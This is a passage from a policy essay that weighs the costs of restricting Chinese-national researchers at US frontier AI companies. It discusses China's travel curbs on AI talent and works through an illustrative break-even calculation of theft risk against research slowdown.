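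China is also trying to keep its own researchers from leaving. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, for fear of leaks and poaching (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that people doing strategically important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. That report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Ghosh 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

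If the report is right, some of the people American companies most want to hire may be unable to come, whatever the United States decides. The limits also make a job in China less attractive to a researcher in San Francisco, who might have to ask an official before attending a conference in Vancouver if she took it. American companies can offer her more freedom, unless an American rule keeps her from the work she came to do.

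### Why the loss might be small

Supporters of restrictions can argue that American companies have advantages no recruitment programme can match. Meta's offers to AI researchers in 2025 were reportedly worth as much as $1 billion over several years, according to City Journal, compared with a Qiming salary of about $100,000. American companies also have far more of the best chips. IFP quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his company's problem was never money but the embargo on high-end chips.

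Both advantages are real and probably explain much of the 87%, but they matter most to people with full access. A researcher who is barred from the newest model gets little benefit from the computing power used to train it, and only a few top researchers receive offers on Meta's scale.

Companies could also train and hire more Americans. A shortage would raise pay and draw more citizens into the field, but slowly, because a doctorate takes five years or more. An earlier CSET study found that two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes were international, and that the number of domestic students had not risen since 1990, despite the high salaries. Federal policy has concentrated on other jobs. When the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was asked in July 2025 how the administration planned to recruit the world's best AI talent, he spoke mostly about training electricians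 and technicians to build and maintain data centres, according to Lawfare. The industry needs these workers, but they cannot replace someone who designs training methods.

The last reply is that departures are a reason to restrict access. Researchers go home under any rule, and those who worked on a company's most sensitive projects take more knowledge with them. Over a decade, keeping Chinese nationals off such projects would reduce what returning researchers know, even if more of them returned. This is a good argument for restricting new hires in a few sensitive jobs, but not for removing current staff.

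### A break-even calculation

A restriction helps a company keep its lead over a foreign rival only if it prevents more expected loss from theft than it causes by slowing research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would shorten the lead by six months and that the chance of a theft is 10% a year. A rule that excludes some of the staff cuts that chance to 7%, which preserves an average of 3% of six months, or 0.18 months of lead a year. If losing those staff slows the company's research by 3%, the company loses 3% of 12 months, or 0.36 months of lead a year, which is twice what the rule preserves.

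If the same rule cut the chance of theft to 2%, it would save 8% of six months, or 0.48 months, and would be worth having. In general, a rule pays for itself when

*d* × *L* > 12 × *s*

where *d* is the fall in the yearly chance of theft, *L* is the number of months a theft would cost, and *s* is the share by which research slows down. With *L* at six months, the results are:

| Yearly chance of theft falls from 10% to | Lead saved per year | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
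|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.18 months | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.30 months | 2.5% |
| 2% | 0.48 months | 4% |
| 0% | 0.60 months | 5% |

A rule that slowed a company by more than 5% would not be worthwhile even if it ended theft altogether. If a fifth of the company's researchers were Chinese nationals, excluding them all would probably slow it by more than that.

The answer depends heavily on how much harm a theft would do. A thief who only catches up cannot take away more than the whole lead, and by some estimates Chinese models are about three months behind American ones. With *L* at three months, the rule that cuts the chance of theft to 2% saves only 0.24 months, which no longer makes up for the 0.36 months it loses. A supporter of exclusion could answer that months of lead are the wrong measure, because a stolen model might help a hostile state attack power grids or design weapons. Someone who thinks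 a theft would do as much harm as losing two years of lead should set *L* at 24, and then even the rule that cuts the chance only to 7% saves 0.72 months, well above what it loses.

The calculation also assumes that excluded researchers don't help the rival. If they made the rival's research 1% faster, the company would lose another 0.12 months a year. Its total loss would then be 0.48 months, the same amount the more effective rule saves.

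A narrower rule that only stopped certain employees from copying model weights, and let them continue their research, would do much better. If it slowed a company's work by 0.5%, the company would lose 0.06 months of work a year, a third of what even the weaker reduction in theft saves. At a company whose controls had already cut the chance of theft to 3%, exclusion could save at most 0.18 months.

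No one has measured the yearly chance of a theft at a frontier AI company, or how much exclusion would reduce it. Nor has anyone measured how many months a stolen model or training method would save a rival, how much a company slows down when it loses a given group of researchers, or how much those researchers speed up their next employer.

The slowdown may be the easiest to estimate. For two weeks in June 2026, Anthropic's foreign staff could not use its two newest models. If their American colleagues kept access, the company could compare how much work each group completed before, during and after the order. That would replace one of the invented numbers with a measured one. However, two weeks without two models is a much milder restriction than a permanent ban, and the comparison would miss everyone who turned down a job because of the order.
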